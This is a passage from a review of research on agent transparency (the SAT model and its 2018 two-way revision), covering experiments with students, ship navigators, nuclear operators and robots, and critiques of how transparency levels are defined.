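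Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft tested one Level 3 item more clearly in the 2024 experiment. For about half the students, the Recommender stated its confidence in each plan. The researchers explained that "highly confident" meant 90% and "somewhat confident" meant 60%. They treat confidence as separate from transparency but acknowledge that it overlaps with Level 3.

The students used this information, but it did not help them overall. When the agent was only somewhat confident, they rejected more wrong plans but also more right ones, took longer, and reported a higher workload.

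People who reject a plan only because it has a 60% chance of being right will be wrong more often than they are right. A 60% confidence message is therefore useful only if it leads people to check the plan and they can find the mistake. In a study by McGuirl and Sarter (2006), by contrast, pilots received low-confidence advice that was right only 25% of the time, so doing the opposite would have been a good strategy.

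This may also explain why uncertainty information improved decisions in the IMPACT follow-up. Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft point out that its displays described uncertainty about the surroundings, such as how fog would affect a vehicle's speed. That gives an operator something more specific to think about than a label like "somewhat confident".

General advice to be careful seems no better. *Calibrating reliance on automated advice* reports another experiment with the vehicle task, in which people whose trust was inappropriate received messages instructing them to take their time and check the display. The messages did not make decisions more accurate, although the fuller display again did.

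### A helicopter's assistant and a talking robot

Roth, Schulte and colleagues in Germany applied the SAT model to an agent that assists a helicopter crew directing unmanned vehicles (*Transparency for a Workload-Adaptive Cognitive Agent in a Manned–Unmanned Teaming Application*, 2020). The agent intervenes more or less depending on how busy the crew is. This makes it hard to predict, because it may take over a task at one time and leave the same task to the crew at another.

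Roth and colleagues added symbols for the events that prompted the agent to step in, its projected outcomes and its uncertainty. They report better situation awareness and performance. According to van de Merwe and colleagues, people also needed less time to judge whether the agent's plans were valid.

The awareness result appeared on SAGAT, which tests what people know, but not on the Situation Awareness Rating Technique (SART), a questionnaire on which people rate their own awareness. SAGAT is the more direct measure.

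This team was not entirely independent of the model's authors. Jessie Chen co-wrote an earlier test of the helicopter agent, *Design and Experimental Validation of Transparent Behavior for a Workload-Adaptive Cognitive Agent* (Brand, Ebersoldt and colleagues, 2018). Two of her co-authors on that paper also worked on the 2020 study.

Guznov and colleagues (2020) found no effect on awareness. Van de Merwe and colleagues describe what appears to be this experiment. Participants watched a simple robot drive around a track and put it back when it strayed. In one condition, the robot reported what it saw and did, for example that it had seen an obstacle on the right and was therefore turning left. In another, it added that it was turning to avoid a collision.

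The first message already contains an action (Level 1) and a reason (Level 2). The addition is nominally Level 3 but provides almost no new information, since anyone who knows that a robot is turning away from an obstacle can guess that the turn is meant to avoid a collision. The lack of an effect is therefore little evidence about forecasts that a person could not make unaided, such as how much battery the robot will have left.

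Participants reported a higher workload with the longer messages, mainly on the question about physical demand. The researchers suspected that this reflected the effort of reading more text. The Recommender's fuller display, however, reduced workload in several experiments, possibly because it used bars and symbols. Gegoff and colleagues suggest the same reason for the faster decisions in their study.

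### Ship navigators and collision avoidance

Most of these participants were students or other non-specialists. *The Influence of Agent Transparency and Complexity on Situation Awareness* (Van de Merwe, Mallam and colleagues, 2024) instead tested 34 ship navigators. They used displays with four levels of transparency to interpret what an automatic system for avoiding collisions and groundings was doing in 16 traffic situations.

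*Operationalising Automation Transparency for Maritime Collision Avoidance* (van de Merwe, Mallam and colleagues, 2023) describes three layers that add up to a full display. According to van de Merwe's dissertation, *Agent Transparency and Human Performance in Supervisory Control*, the team first observed and interviewed 11 navigators to find out what a supervisor would need to know. They then sorted the information by the stages through which a system processes it. The layers are not SAT levels, but the right-hand column gives the closest match in the SAT model.

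| Layer | What the radar display shows | Closest SAT level |
|---|---|---|
| Decision | The ship's planned track for the next 18 minutes; whether it intends to give way; its current and next actions | 1, with part of 3 |
| Analysis | The ships it considers a risk and the type of conflict; where it has room to manoeuvre; what it considered in choosing a safe speed | 2 |
| Input | Every ship it has detected and how it classified each one; the state of its sensors | Mostly 1 |

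The layers present the system's processing in reverse order, starting with the decision, then the analysis behind it, and then the raw inputs. The designers reasoned that a supervisor first wants to know whether the ship will avoid the collision. The SAT model puts both what an agent perceives and what it proposes to do at Level 1, but here the proposal is in the first layer and the perceptions are in the last. No layer is devoted to projected outcomes or their uncertainty, so the experiment can't show whether Level 3 helps.

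Greater transparency improved the navigators' situation awareness without increasing their workload, but they took longer to understand what the system had decided when the display included its reasoning.

Complex situations, in which obstacles limited where the ship could go, raised navigators' workload and slowed them down whatever the display. They also reduced awareness, except at SA Level 2, where transparency cancelled out the effect and navigators still understood the system's reasoning. This is good evidence for explanations, because they helped in the situations where a supervisor is most likely to misunderstand the system.

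The navigators' task was to understand the system, so the results don't show whether they would have taken over at the right moment. It is also unclear whether the delay matters. A few more seconds are harmless if the ship's turns are planned many minutes ahead, but not if another vessel suddenly changes course. The team warns developers to take care with time-critical uses.

Madsen, Brandsæter and colleagues, including van de Merwe, reached a more cautious conclusion in *Improving decision transparency in autonomous maritime collision avoidance* (2024). Participants preferred the layers that supported SA Level 3, but the added layers did not improve awareness at every level. Madsen and colleagues also saw a tendency towards passive decision-making, similar to the Australian students' readiness to agree. A supervisor who can see a planned track may be less inclined to work out another.

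### Nuclear operators

*Human Performance Benefits of The Automation Transparency Design Principle* (Skraaning and Jamieson, 2021) reports three experiments that did not use the SAT model but are a useful comparison because the participants were licensed nuclear plant operators. The automation controlled individual plant components in the first two experiments and carried out whole procedures, as an agent might, in the third.

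For the component-level automation, the researchers showed automatic activity beside the relevant equipment and gave operators separate displays for monitoring controllers in detail. In their review, van de Merwe and colleagues report that operators responded faster to disturbances, detected more problems, completed more of their goals and found the task less complex.

The second experiment came close to testing SAT Level 2. Operators heard no message, a spoken message about which equipment had failed, or a message that also explained why it had failed. They rated their own awareness higher when they heard the explanation. Greater transparency had not raised these ratings in the first experiment, where the system reported only what had happened.

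In the third experiment, the agent started up the plant from cold and the operators stepped in when it was interrupted. The additional displays showed the agent's current step, its list of actions, its alerts and its history. Operators without these displays had to infer what the agent was doing from the plant's own readings. The displays did not improve awareness, workload or the number of goals the operators achieved. Operators who had them detected fewer problems in the plant and checked its information less often.

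This result looks unfavorable to the SAT model, which is about agents rather than equipment such as valves and pumps, but the experiment can't show whether the problem was the kind of automation, the content of the displays or their position. The displays mainly showed what the agent was doing and had done, which is Level 1 information. As described in the review, they did not give its reasons or projections. They were also on separate screens, so an operator who watched the agent may have had less time to watch the plant.

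### Which additions helped, and whom

The table groups the results by what the researchers added to the display.

| Addition | Participants | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Reasons | Nuclear operators, second experiment | Higher self-rated awareness |
| Reasons | Ship navigators | Slower comprehension, but awareness improved as transparency increased |
| Reasons and projections together | Students with the Recommender | More right advice accepted, no more wrong advice rejected |
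| Reasons, projections and uncertainty | Users of the helicopter agent | Better awareness on SAGAT but not on SART |
| Calculations behind the scores, labelled Level 3 | Mostly students, with the Recommender | More right advice accepted, faster decisions, lower workload |
| Purpose of an action, nominally Level 3 | Users of the talking robot | No change in awareness, higher workload |
| Overall confidence | Students with the Recommender | No net benefit |

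The evidence is strongest for showing the agent's reasons (Level 2), particularly when combined with the gains from Level 2 in the Army's Plan A and RoboLeader experiments. The evidence for projections (Level 3) is weaker because few researchers have tested them separately. None of these outside experiments clearly added a useful forecast to a display that already showed the agent's reasons, so the IMPACT follow-up by Stowers and colleagues remains the better evidence for Level 3.

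It is hard to say whether professionals respond differently from students, because none of these experiments gave both groups the same task. Students with the Recommender usually judged one piece of advice at a time, and the fuller display often made them faster. The navigators had to understand a whole traffic situation, and seeing the system's reasoning slowed them down.

Professionals, too, seem to be able to have the problems found with students, since the nuclear operators checked less when they could watch the agent on its own displays. Their experience might help them use an explanation once they read it. The Australian students who benefited most from the fuller display had already completed 100 missions, though that is very little experience compared with a navigator's years at sea.

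Chen summarizes a study by Chien and colleagues (2020) that compared how participants in the United States, Taiwan and Turkey worked with a planning agent. Transparency changed how often participants followed the agent's recommendations, but the effect depended on their culture. Participants from Taiwan, which represented "face" culture in the study, were more inclined to accept recommendations that the agent did not explain.

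## The 2018 revision: two-way, continuously updated transparency

In nearly all of these experiments, explanations went one way, from the agent to the person. In 2018, Chen, Lakhmani, Stowers, Selkowitz, Wright and Barnes argued in *Situation awareness-based agent transparency and human-autonomy teaming effectiveness* that one-way explanations would not be enough for the agents they expected the military to use. An agent would also need to know what its operator intended, and each side would have to keep the other up to date as the mission changed. They called their expanded version the Dynamic SAT model.

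### What the first model left out

The 2014 model suits an agent that proposes a plan and waits for a person's decision. Chen, Lakhmani and colleagues expected agents to become teammates that share decisions with a person, an arrangement called "mixed initiative". In its simplest form, the agent reports urgent news or asks about something unclear. A more capable agent takes over in predefined circumstances, such as when the operator is overloaded or too slow to react. The most capable agent decides whether to take the lead by comparing its own abilities with the operator's, so it needs to know something about the operator.

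Plans also change during a mission, and the earlier experiments hardly tested this. In *Issues in Human‒Agent Communication*, Barnes, Lakhmani and colleagues (2019) acknowledge that the SAT experiments measured static decisions, each "a frozen slice of time" that did not depend on earlier trials. On a real mission, earlier decisions limit later ones, as when a detour uses half the battery.

Finally, the operator often has information the agent lacks. In the Plan A experiment, a participant who had heard the commander's intent could choose Plan B, but had no way to tell the agent why. Without the reason, an agent may well repeat the mistake.

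Chen, Lakhmani and colleagues based their remedy on research on human teams, which work well when their members have compatible knowledge of the task and of one another. Barnes and colleagues warn that human teams are only a metaphor for teams of people and agents. An agent works from formal rules, probabilities and optimization, while people also use rules of thumb, emotion and imagery. For example, a person told to "put a glass of water down" looks for a table, but an agent might put the glass on the floor.

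### Three components and six links

The three SAT levels reappear in the revision as three components of the agent's decisions: goals and actions, reasoning, and projections.

In the revised model, unlike the original, each component affects the other two. Chen, Lakhmani and colleagues illustrate this with a hypothetical autonomous vehicle that has to visit a tree and a sign, and chooses to visit the tree first. The "feed-forward" links run from the plan towards its expected results, and the "feedback" links run the other way.

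| Link | What happens in general | What happens to the vehicle |
|---|---|---|
| Feed-forward: goals and actions to projections | Choosing a plan narrows the outcomes the agent expects | It expects to reach the tree and not the sign |
| Feed-forward: goals and actions to reasoning | The plan determines which constraints and opportunities matter | It concentrates on whatever affects the trip to the tree |
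| Feed-forward: reasoning to projections | A new constraint changes the forecast and its uncertainty | It meets an obstruction and revises its forecast |
| Feedback: projections to reasoning | Experience teaches the agent about its limits and surroundings | After reaching the tree, it takes the obstruction into account for the next trip |
| Feedback: reasoning to goals and actions | Better understanding suggests a different plan or goal | It picks a route to the sign that avoids the obstruction |
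| Feedback: projections to goals and actions | A gap between forecast and reality makes the agent replan | It expected to reach the sign but is stuck in a mud puddle, so it makes getting out its new goal |

The new goal activates the feed-forward links again. For the moment, the mud is relevant instead of the road to the sign, and the vehicle needs a new forecast of whether it can get out.

When one component changes, the display needs to update the others too, or at least mark them as out of date. Suppose the screen shows the new goal, "get out of mud", next to the old forecast, "arrive at sign 14:20". The forecast was reasonable when the vehicle made it, but an operator who relies on it now will expect the wrong arrival time.

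The 2018 paper also describes its "independent" SAT levels as "interrelated". They can be both because a change in the agent's reasons should change its forecast, even when the operator sees only the forecast.

### The human's privileged loop

Many things outside the agent, such as terrain and weather, affect its decisions. A human teammate has what Chen, Lakhmani and colleagues call a "privileged loop" into those decisions, and can intervene in any of the three components at any time. The operator could tell the vehicle to visit the sign first (goals and actions), point out that someone has cleared the obstruction (reasoning), or warn that soft ground will make it arrive later than it expects (projections).

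Barnes and colleagues give a military example in which the human is the "senior partner". An agent sends a ground robot to watch a bridge, but the robot falls behind schedule and the task becomes more urgent. The operator can tell the agent to give timeliness more weight and then review its revised plan, or can suggest sending a drone and let the agent work out the consequences.

A little arithmetic shows how these two interventions differ. Suppose the agent scores each vehicle out of 10 for speed and for endurance (how long it can keep watching), and gives speed a weight of *w*:

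$$\text{score} = w \times \text{speed} + (1-w) \times \text{endurance}$$

Suppose the ground robot scores 2 for speed and 9 for endurance, and the drone scores 9 and 4. With *w* at 0.3, the robot has the higher weighted score, 6.9 to 5.5. If the operator raises *w* to 0.5, the drone has the higher score, 6.5 to 5.5. The choice changes when *w* is about 0.42.

To adjust the weight, the operator has to know that the agent is trading speed against endurance, which is SAT Level 2 information. Ordering the drone only requires knowing the current plan. However, a new weight may affect every later decision, not just the current one. If the operator forgets to lower it after the emergency, the agent will keep favouring fast vehicles when it no longer needs to. A two-way display should therefore show operators their own earlier instructions as well as the agent's reasoning.

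Operators also have to notice that they should intervene. Chen, Lakhmani and colleagues cite a 1997 flight-planning study by Smith, McCoy and Layton, in which 36% of participants who saw the system's poor recommendation before exploring for themselves chose it. Chen and colleagues hope that a reciprocal relationship will reduce this bias. It might, but an operator who has already accepted the agent's view of a problem has little reason to correct it.

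People may not use the channel much, either. *Bidirectional Communications in Human–Agent Teaming* (Wright, Lakhmani and colleagues, 2022) describes an earlier experiment by Fong and colleagues in which participants guided a robot by remote control. The robot and the participant could ask each other questions. Most participants answered the robot's questions, but none asked it any.

### Who does what

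The revision also covers teamwork transparency, which means making clear which tasks belong to the human, the agent or both. For this, Chen, Lakhmani and colleagues draw on a model that Joseph Lyons of the US Air Force Research Laboratory published in 2013.

Lyons distinguishes robot-to-human transparency, which covers what a robot conveys about itself and its surroundings, from robot-of-human transparency, which covers what it conveys about its understanding of the person and the team. Lakhmani's (2019) doctoral dissertation, *Transparency and Communication Patterns in Human-Robot Teaming*, lists six types of information in the model. The table applies each type to the supply robot, with an invented message and the closest match in the 2014 SAT model.

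| Information in Lyons's model | Kind | What the robot's display might read | Closest SAT level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intention behind the system | Robot-to-human | "Purpose: carry supplies for the squad" | Partly 1 |
| Task | Robot-to-human | "40% of route complete" | 1 |
| Analytical principles | Robot-to-human | "Firm ground preferred to shortest route" | 2 |
| Environment | Robot-to-human | "Rough ground on valley track" | 2 |
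| Teamwork | Robot-of-human | "Robot plans route. Squad leader approves detours." | None |
| The human's state | Robot-of-human | "No reply for five minutes. Squad leader probably busy." | None |

Neither model contains the other, since Lyons's model has no separate category for forecasts. In a 2014 paper, Lyons and Havig argue that good teamwork requires shared awareness and shared intent, not just a person's understanding of a machine.

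Teamwork information is meant to prevent misunderstandings about who is doing what, which can persist even when the agent is described well. Suppose a soldier and a robot are guarding a building, and each assumes the other is watching the back door. The robot's display may show its own position, reasons and forecast accurately without revealing the mistake. A line that reads "back door: soldier" would show the soldier that the robot is relying on them to watch that door.

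The ASM robot's display was a first step toward two-way transparency because it showed how the robot interpreted the squad's actions, but participants could not correct that interpretation.

### A hypothesis in 2018

The experiments in the 2018 paper support parts of the original model but don't test the revision. Chen, Lakhmani and colleagues are suitably cautious about the revision's benefits. They "posit" that two-way communication could preserve the advantages of transparency without giving operators too much information, which they thought had been a problem for RoboLeader's users. An operator who can tell an agent what information they need doesn't have to read everything it might show.

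In an Army Research Laboratory statement, *Army scientists improve human-agent teaming by making AI agents more transparent* (2018), Chen called two-way transparency conceptually straightforward but "quite challenging to implement in real time". Chen also hypothesized that transparency from the human should help the agent plan.

Two-way transparency is difficult in practice because people need time to explain themselves to the agent. A squad leader under fire won't stop to enter a list of priorities. Chen, Lakhmani and colleagues suggested adding a chat box to the planning display used in their IMPACT experiments, but this would have required well-trained users or an agent that could read ordinary language. In 2019, Barnes and colleagues considered assistants such as Siri and Alexa too limited for complex joint work. Language models have since overcome much of this limitation, but people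 still need time to type or speak.

Some of the explaining can happen before a mission. *Designing for Bi-Directional Transparency in Human-AI-Robot-Teaming* (2021) describes mutual understanding as something people can build, break and repair at various stages of a technology's life. For example, a squad could agree with its robot beforehand that safety matters more than speed, and then report only exceptions.

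The agent could also infer what a person wants by watching them, and ask when it needs confirmation. Lakhmani tested a simple version of this.

### A robot that asks questions

Lakhmani's dissertation describes the Dynamic SAT model as "untested". In its experiment, 40 people with an average age of 21 worked with a simulated robot to secure a building. The robot searched inside while the participant watched the area outside and clicked a button to identify people, vehicles, obstacles and intruders. Each six-minute scenario had 28 events.

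Each participant completed four scenarios, one for each combination of two displays and two kinds of communication. One display showed the robot's goal, reason and projected outcome. The other added a second set of icons showing the robot's estimate of the participant's goal, reason and projected outcome. In half the scenarios, the robot also asked, "What is your current priority?", and the participant could choose either keeping information flowing or protecting the robot.

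| Average per scenario | Robot asks | Robot does not ask | *p* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Events identified correctly (out of 28) | 26.5 | 26.9 | .02 |
| Events missed | 1.15 | 0.84 | .04 |
| Robot seems animate (1 to 5) | 2.87 | 2.67 | .02 |
| Robot seems likeable (1 to 5) | 3.33 | 3.14 | .05 |
| Robot seems intelligent (1 to 5) | 3.91 | 3.67 | .02 |

People liked the robot more when it asked questions, but they did their own job slightly worse, making about one fewer correct identification for every two scenarios. The questions did not significantly affect situation awareness, workload or trust.

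Most of the loss came from adding questions to the display that showed only the robot's own reasoning, which reduced average correct identifications from 27.3 to 26.3. When the display also showed what the robot believed about the participant, the averages were 26.7 with questions and 26.6 without. The extra icons did not make the questions useful, because even without questions, performance with the icons was about as low as performance with questions on the simpler display. Lakhmani attributes this to communication overhead, the time and attention that team members spend keeping one another informed.

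On their own, the extra icons had no significant effect on any measure. SA Level 2 scores were somewhat higher with them (77% compared with 72%, *p* = .07), and Lakhmani suggests that both SA Level 2 and SA Level 3 may have benefited. The claim about SA Level 3 looks like the result of a copying error, because the dissertation has identical test statistics for the two levels, but the SA Level 3 averages in its appendix are about 43% with either display.

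Participants had little reason to study the icons, because they already knew their own priorities and Lakhmani had designed the robot never to misread them. The simulation also followed a fixed script, so the icons could not help anyone keep intruders out. The Dynamic SAT model predicts that an agent will plan better if it knows what the human wants. This experiment measured the burden on a person of supplying that information, but the robot had no chance to benefit from it.

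This drawback may also depend on the interface. Participants had to answer with a mouse click on one screen while watching for events on another. Lakhmani suggests that spoken answers might interfere less.

### When the robot answers back

Wright and colleagues used a similar task to examine what should happen after a person answers the robot's question. Thirty-two people (average age 20) completed the experiment. When someone entered the area, the robot asked the participant whether it had correctly judged who that person was and what they were doing. Participants confirmed its judgement or chose a correction from three options.

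For 15 participants, the exchange ended there, a style the researchers call "directive". For the other 17, the robot then reported whether it agreed with the participant's answer ("nondirective"). Everyone completed one scenario with light traffic and one with heavy traffic, in which something appeared about every 10 seconds and every five seconds, respectively.

The robot's reply seems to have distracted participants. Those who received it identified 59% of the people in the area correctly, compared with 73% in the other group, though this difference was not statistically significant (*p* = .122). In heavy traffic they took 6.0 seconds to identify a dangerous person, compared with 4.0 seconds for the other group (*p* = .022). The groups did not differ in trust or situation awareness.

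They reported less physical demand than the other group, even though their eye movements suggested a higher mental workload. Wright and colleagues suggest that feedback from the robot made people feel more competent, so they noticed less of the effort. If so, a designer who relied on workload questionnaires would miss the higher workload.

These results are weak evidence. For the identification task, Wright and colleagues estimate that their tests had less than a 30% chance of detecting a real effect. They therefore set significance aside and counted any difference larger than half a standard deviation as worth reporting. With groups this small, the standard error of such a difference is about:

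$$\sqrt{\frac{1}{17}+\frac{1}{15}} \approx 0.35$$

A difference of 0.5 is only about 1.4 standard errors. If the robot's reply had no effect, chance would produce a difference at least that large in roughly one comparison in six, and the researchers made dozens of comparisons.

The experiment could not show whether two-way communication is better than one-way, because both groups had two-way communication. Wright and colleagues nonetheless write in their introduction that comparing the two would reveal the relative usefulness of the two SAT models. Participants' answers again had no effect on the simulation's outcome. In their conclusion, Wright and colleagues cite the 2018 paper as having "demonstrated" the benefits of two-way communication, but that paper had only proposed them.

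A fairer test would let people's answers change what the agent does. The agent would sometimes be wrong about its teammate's intentions, half the participants would be able to correct it, and the researchers would compare how well the two groups' missions went. That comparison would reflect both the time people spend on corrections and the mistakes those corrections prevent.

### Is it still a model of what to display?

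Chen and colleagues defined transparency in 2014 as a quality of an interface, and the first model lists what the interface should show. The six links instead describe how the agent arrives at its decisions.

The links between the model's three components are too general to test easily as a description of agents. Three components allow only six one-way links, and the model includes all of them, so it can't predict that a change in one component will affect a second but not a third. An agent that never learns from its failed forecasts lacks one of these links, but it is unclear whether this makes the model wrong or the agent inadequate.

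The description also fits some agents better than others. A neural network might turn camera images directly into steering commands, with no separate "reasoning" step. Barnes and colleagues note that such opaque systems may need an extra software layer to make their results understandable. The reasons on the screen would then come from that layer, and the SAT model's arrows would describe the explanation instead of the decision.

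The links are more useful as requirements for the interface, which should keep the goals, reasons and forecasts it shows consistent and let the operator correct each one. Both requirements can be tested. To test consistency, one group could use a display that updates all three after a change of plan, and another could use one that updates only the plan. If the second group doesn't act on outdated forecasts more often than the first, designers need not worry much about the links.

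Two-way transparency is harder to fit into the 2014 definition, which describes a quality of an interface, because it also depends on what the person communicates. If a soldier never answers the robot's questions and the robot guesses the wrong priority, the display may not be at fault. Researchers would need to measure separately how well the person understands the agent and how closely the agent's record of the person's intentions matches those intentions. Lakhmani's robot was always right about its teammate, so the second measure would have added no information.

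### The Agent Teaming Situation Awareness framework

Gao, Xu and colleagues (2023) move further away from displays in *Agent Teaming Situation Awareness (ATSA)*. They object that the original SAT model covers the operator's awareness but neglects the AI's. They credit the Dynamic SAT model with making the exchange two-way, but argue that it fails to explain *why* transparency helps. They think it helps by giving teammates a common mental model, and add that teams need more than transparency to succeed.

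Their framework describes the human and the AI with the same cycle, which they adapt from earlier psychological theory. A mental model of the situation guides action. Action changes the world or reveals more of it, and the new information changes the mental model. The team as a whole has a similar cycle, made up of "teaming understanding", "teaming control" and the world its members share.

A "transactive part," the knowledge and actions that members exchange, connects each member's cycle to the team's. Gao and colleagues take this idea from the theory of distributed situation awareness, in which teammates' knowledge must be compatible but need not be identical. For example, the squad leader doesn't need to know the temperature of the robot's motor unless it will delay the water.

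Teaming understanding has three dimensions:

- Its content concerns the team, the task and how members communicate.
- Its process follows Endsley's three levels.
- Its state is how readily each piece of information comes to mind.

Endsley's levels, which shaped the whole SAT model, are therefore only one dimension of one part of this framework. The third dimension is a useful addition because an operator may have read that the robot is unreliable in mud and still not think of it when the robot proposes a muddy road. Checking the display's contents would not reveal this problem, and a questionnaire that asks directly about mud might not either.

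Teaming control covers how the human and the AI compensate for each other's weaknesses and divide the work. The division can change during a mission. Gao and colleagues expect the two to learn from each other over many cycles and develop a longer-term working relationship. Neither version of the SAT model describes this in detail.

The framework's breadth makes it harder to use. A designer can turn the 2014 lists into a screen fairly directly, but "teaming understanding" could include almost anything the team knows. Gao and colleagues also assert that team performance will not suffer as long as teaming understanding and teaming control remain good, however badly the process between them deteriorates. To keep this claim from being true by definition, researchers testing it would have to measure understanding and control independently of team performance.

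Like Barnes and colleagues, Gao and colleagues give the human the final say. But they also want safeguards against "excessive control", for example by a drunk driver or a suicidal pilot, and an AI that stops a drunk driver overrules a human. The privileged loop in the Dynamic SAT model raises a milder form of the same problem. If a squad leader misreads the map and orders the robot onto a mined road, the robot should at least be able to object, and someone has to decide in advance what happens if the leader insists. The robot in the experiment by Wright and colleagues could disagree with its teammate, but which of them was right had no consequences.

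## Ambiguities in the three levels

The 2018 revision linked the three levels to one another but left open what belongs in each. Designers can tolerate some ambiguity, because a useful item on the screen helps the operator whatever its label. It is a bigger problem for experimenters, because if one laboratory's "Level 2" display contains information that another puts at Level 3, they cannot combine their results to find out what either level does.

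Gyrd Skraaning and Greg Jamieson criticized the SAT model in HWR-1250, a report for the Halden Reactor Project, a nuclear research programme in Norway. Skraaning and colleagues later summarized the report's objections as weak conceptual foundations, ambiguous content and structure, conceptual overreach and unconvincing early evidence. They still call the model the most ambitious formulation of seeing-into transparency.

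Skraaning and colleagues distinguish verification (checking that a display follows the model) from validation (checking that the model's predictions come true). Verification has to come first, because a display that doesn't follow the model can't show whether the model works. They found single displays in which information meant for one level appeared at another, and inconsistencies between displays from the laboratory that created the model.

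### Six items from one display

The lists in the 2014 report make such differences hard to avoid. The table lists six items that the supply robot from the earlier example might show, sorted using only the text by Chen and colleagues.

| Item on the display | Where the 2014 text puts it | SAT level |
|---|---|---|
| "Goal: take supplies to rally point" | Level 1: current goal | 1 |
| "Battery 70%" | Level 1: available fuel, as part of a vehicle's health. Level 2: available resources, such as fuel | **1 and 2** |
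| "Ridge road within climbing limit" | Level 1: confirmation that the robot is capable of carrying out its plan. Level 2: feasibility | **1 and 2** |
| "Ridge road 1 km longer, but firmer" | Level 2: trade-offs between alternatives | 2 |
| "Late on 3 of last 5 muddy trips" | Level 2: history of past performance. Level 3: history of past performance | **2 and 3** |
| "Expected arrival 14:20–14:35" | Level 2: time to target, as a reason for choosing a vehicle. Level 3: time to complete objectives | **2 and 3** |

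Four of the six items fit two levels. The selection favours doubtful cases, so this proportion is not an estimate of how common they are. Past performance is the clearest case, because the same phrase appears in the lists for both levels.

The best defence of the levels is that the same fact can serve different purposes. If the robot avoids a muddy track because it was late on three of its last five muddy trips, that record is a reason for its choice, which belongs at Level 2. If the robot is about to cross mud anyway, the same record is a warning that it may arrive late, which belongs at Level 3. An item's level would then depend on whether it shows the operator what the robot is doing, why, or what will happen.

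This rule is sensible and classifies most of the items in the table. But it means that a list of what a display shows is not enough to assign each item to a level. If the line about muddy trips appears by itself in a corner of the screen, one squad leader may read it as a reason and another as a warning. An experimenter who adds the line as Level 2 information may therefore be adding some Level 3 information too.

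The rule is less helpful for graphics that both explain the agent's reasoning and forecast an outcome. The 2014 report puts the fuel blocks described earlier at Level 2 because they help explain why the agent chose a vehicle. But they also turn red when a plan would take the fuel below the refuelling line, which is a forecast. Hazard icons are similar. The one for rough ground is at Level 2, but it warns that the motor may overheat if the robot goes that way.

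Researchers have placed maps that shade dangerous areas at all three levels. Chen and colleagues recommend such maps for Level 3, then use one as an example of Level 1 information for IMPACT. In the first ASM experiment, the researchers added coloured hazard zones to the status display to reach Level 2.

Experimenters could find such problems early by asking two people to sort a display's items independently. Some of their agreement would be luck, which a statistic called Cohen's kappa corrects for:

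$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here *p*ₒ is the share of items on which the two sorters agree, and *p*ₑ is the share on which they would agree by chance. Suppose they sort 30 items and agree on 20, or about 67%. If each sorter puts a third of the items at each level, they would agree on about 33% by chance, so kappa is 0.5, halfway between chance and perfect agreement. The experimenter could then rewrite or drop the disputed items.

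*A Review of Transparency (seeing-into) Models* (Rajabiyazdi and Jamieson, 2020) compared four models: the SAT model, its dynamic revision, Lyons's model and the Coactive System Model, which is about whether people can observe, predict and direct the automation. According to van de Merwe and colleagues, the review found that experimenters differed over which information belonged to which SAT level, and this may have affected their results.

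### Planning and reasoning

Chen and colleagues put the agent's "planning process" at Level 1 and its "reasoning process" at Level 2. In ordinary English, a robot that is planning a route is reasoning about it, so the two phrases could describe the same thing.

Their text does offer a way to separate Levels 1 and 2. It limits Level 1 to "rudimentary" details of the planning, such as the routes the agent might take. "Comparing valley track and ridge road" would therefore be Level 1, and "valley track rejected because of rough ground" would be Level 2. The boundary is still imprecise, since someone has to decide which details are rudimentary.

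The confusion probably comes from the model's sources. Level 1 includes purpose, process and performance, which are Lee and See's three grounds for trust. Their "process" includes the automation's algorithms, which sound much more like Level 2. Chen and colleagues made "process" fit Level 1 by narrowing it to the agent's intent, planning and progress.

*A transparency-based action model implemented in a robotic physical trainer* (2024) omits that narrowing when it summarizes Level 1 as the robot's purpose, process and performance. A designer working from this summary could reasonably explain the robot's algorithm at Level 1 and have little left to explain at Level 2. The criticism that the SAT model has weak foundations has some merit here, because the theories behind it divide information in different ways and the 2014 report does not fully reconcile them.

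The overlap may have affected the second ASM experiment, in which even the simplest display, SAT 1, showed the factor that most influenced the robot's reasoning. Participants with SAT 1 could therefore already see part of why the robot was acting, which could be one reason the researchers reported no gain from SAT 1+2.

In their review, van de Merwe and colleagues divide an ASM display more neatly, with current resources at Level 1, priorities at Level 2 and future resources at Level 3. A reader who assumes the second experiment's displays were divided this way would overestimate how strongly its result counts against Level 2.

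*Designing Intent Communication for Agent-Human Collaboration* (Li, Chiossi and colleagues, 2025) also proposes three transparency levels based on Endsley's, but it puts goals at Level 2, with constraints and decision logic, rather than at Level 1. One argument for this is that a goal often explains an action. For example, the robot is climbing the ridge because it is going to the rally point. But a display that stopped at the paper's Level 1 could show the robot's battery and sensors without showing where it was going.

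### Plans and forecasts

The SAT model puts intentions and proposed actions at Level 1, although they concern the future, as Level 3 does. Li and colleagues put planned actions at Level 3, with predicted outcomes. One of their examples is a cleaning robot that projects its intended path onto the floor. Under the 2014 lists, an intended path is Level 1 information. If people worked better around this robot, one laboratory could attribute the benefit to Level 3 and another could attribute it to Level 1.

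The SAT model's division between intentions and forecasts has a good rationale. An intention is something the agent has now, whereas a forecast is about what will happen later. If the robot intends to take the ridge road but breaks down on the way, "intends to take ridge road" was true when the leader read it, and "will arrive by 14:35" was false. Operators benefit from knowing the difference because an order can change the robot's intention but not the condition of the road.

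Chen and colleagues do not apply this division consistently. For IMPACT, they recommend that when a vehicle loses contact with its operator, the operator should be shown where it was going, where it is programmed to go when contact fails, and where it will go once contact returns. They put this advice under Level 2, although all three are plans.

The SAT model's definition of transparency is also ambiguous. It includes the agent's "future plans", which could mean what the agent intends to do next (Level 1) or refer loosely to its projections (Level 3).

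Li and colleagues usefully add a separate classification of messages by how far-reaching they are. Operational messages cover immediate actions, tactical messages cover short sequences of actions, and strategic messages cover broad goals. For the supply robot, these might be "turning left", "ridge road, then ford" and "keep squad supplied until Friday". All three are intentions, so a designer could keep them all at SAT Level 1 while recording how far ahead each one extends.

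### Uncertainty about what?

The 2014 definition of Level 3 ties uncertainty to the agent's projections, but a robot can be just as unsure about the present. For example, the later ASM display used a larger, fainter area to show a hazard, such as an enemy, whose current location was uncertain.

Chen and colleagues had already gone beyond their definition in their advice to designers. In their plans for ASM, they put missing information, such as an unknown signal strength, at Level 2. For IMPACT, they recommended that Level 3 include the reliability of each factor behind a plan, with an old weather report as an example. In the RoboLeader experiments, however, the researchers treated the age of a report as Level 2 information.

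In the second ASM experiment, uncertainty was a fourth step after Level 3, but in the Plan A experiment it was part of the Level 3 display. A summary that compares "Level 3" in the two experiments is comparing a display without uncertainty to one with it.

A separate step makes sense in an experiment, because it shows whether uncertainty adds anything to a forecast. For design, it seems better to treat uncertainty as something that can qualify any item:

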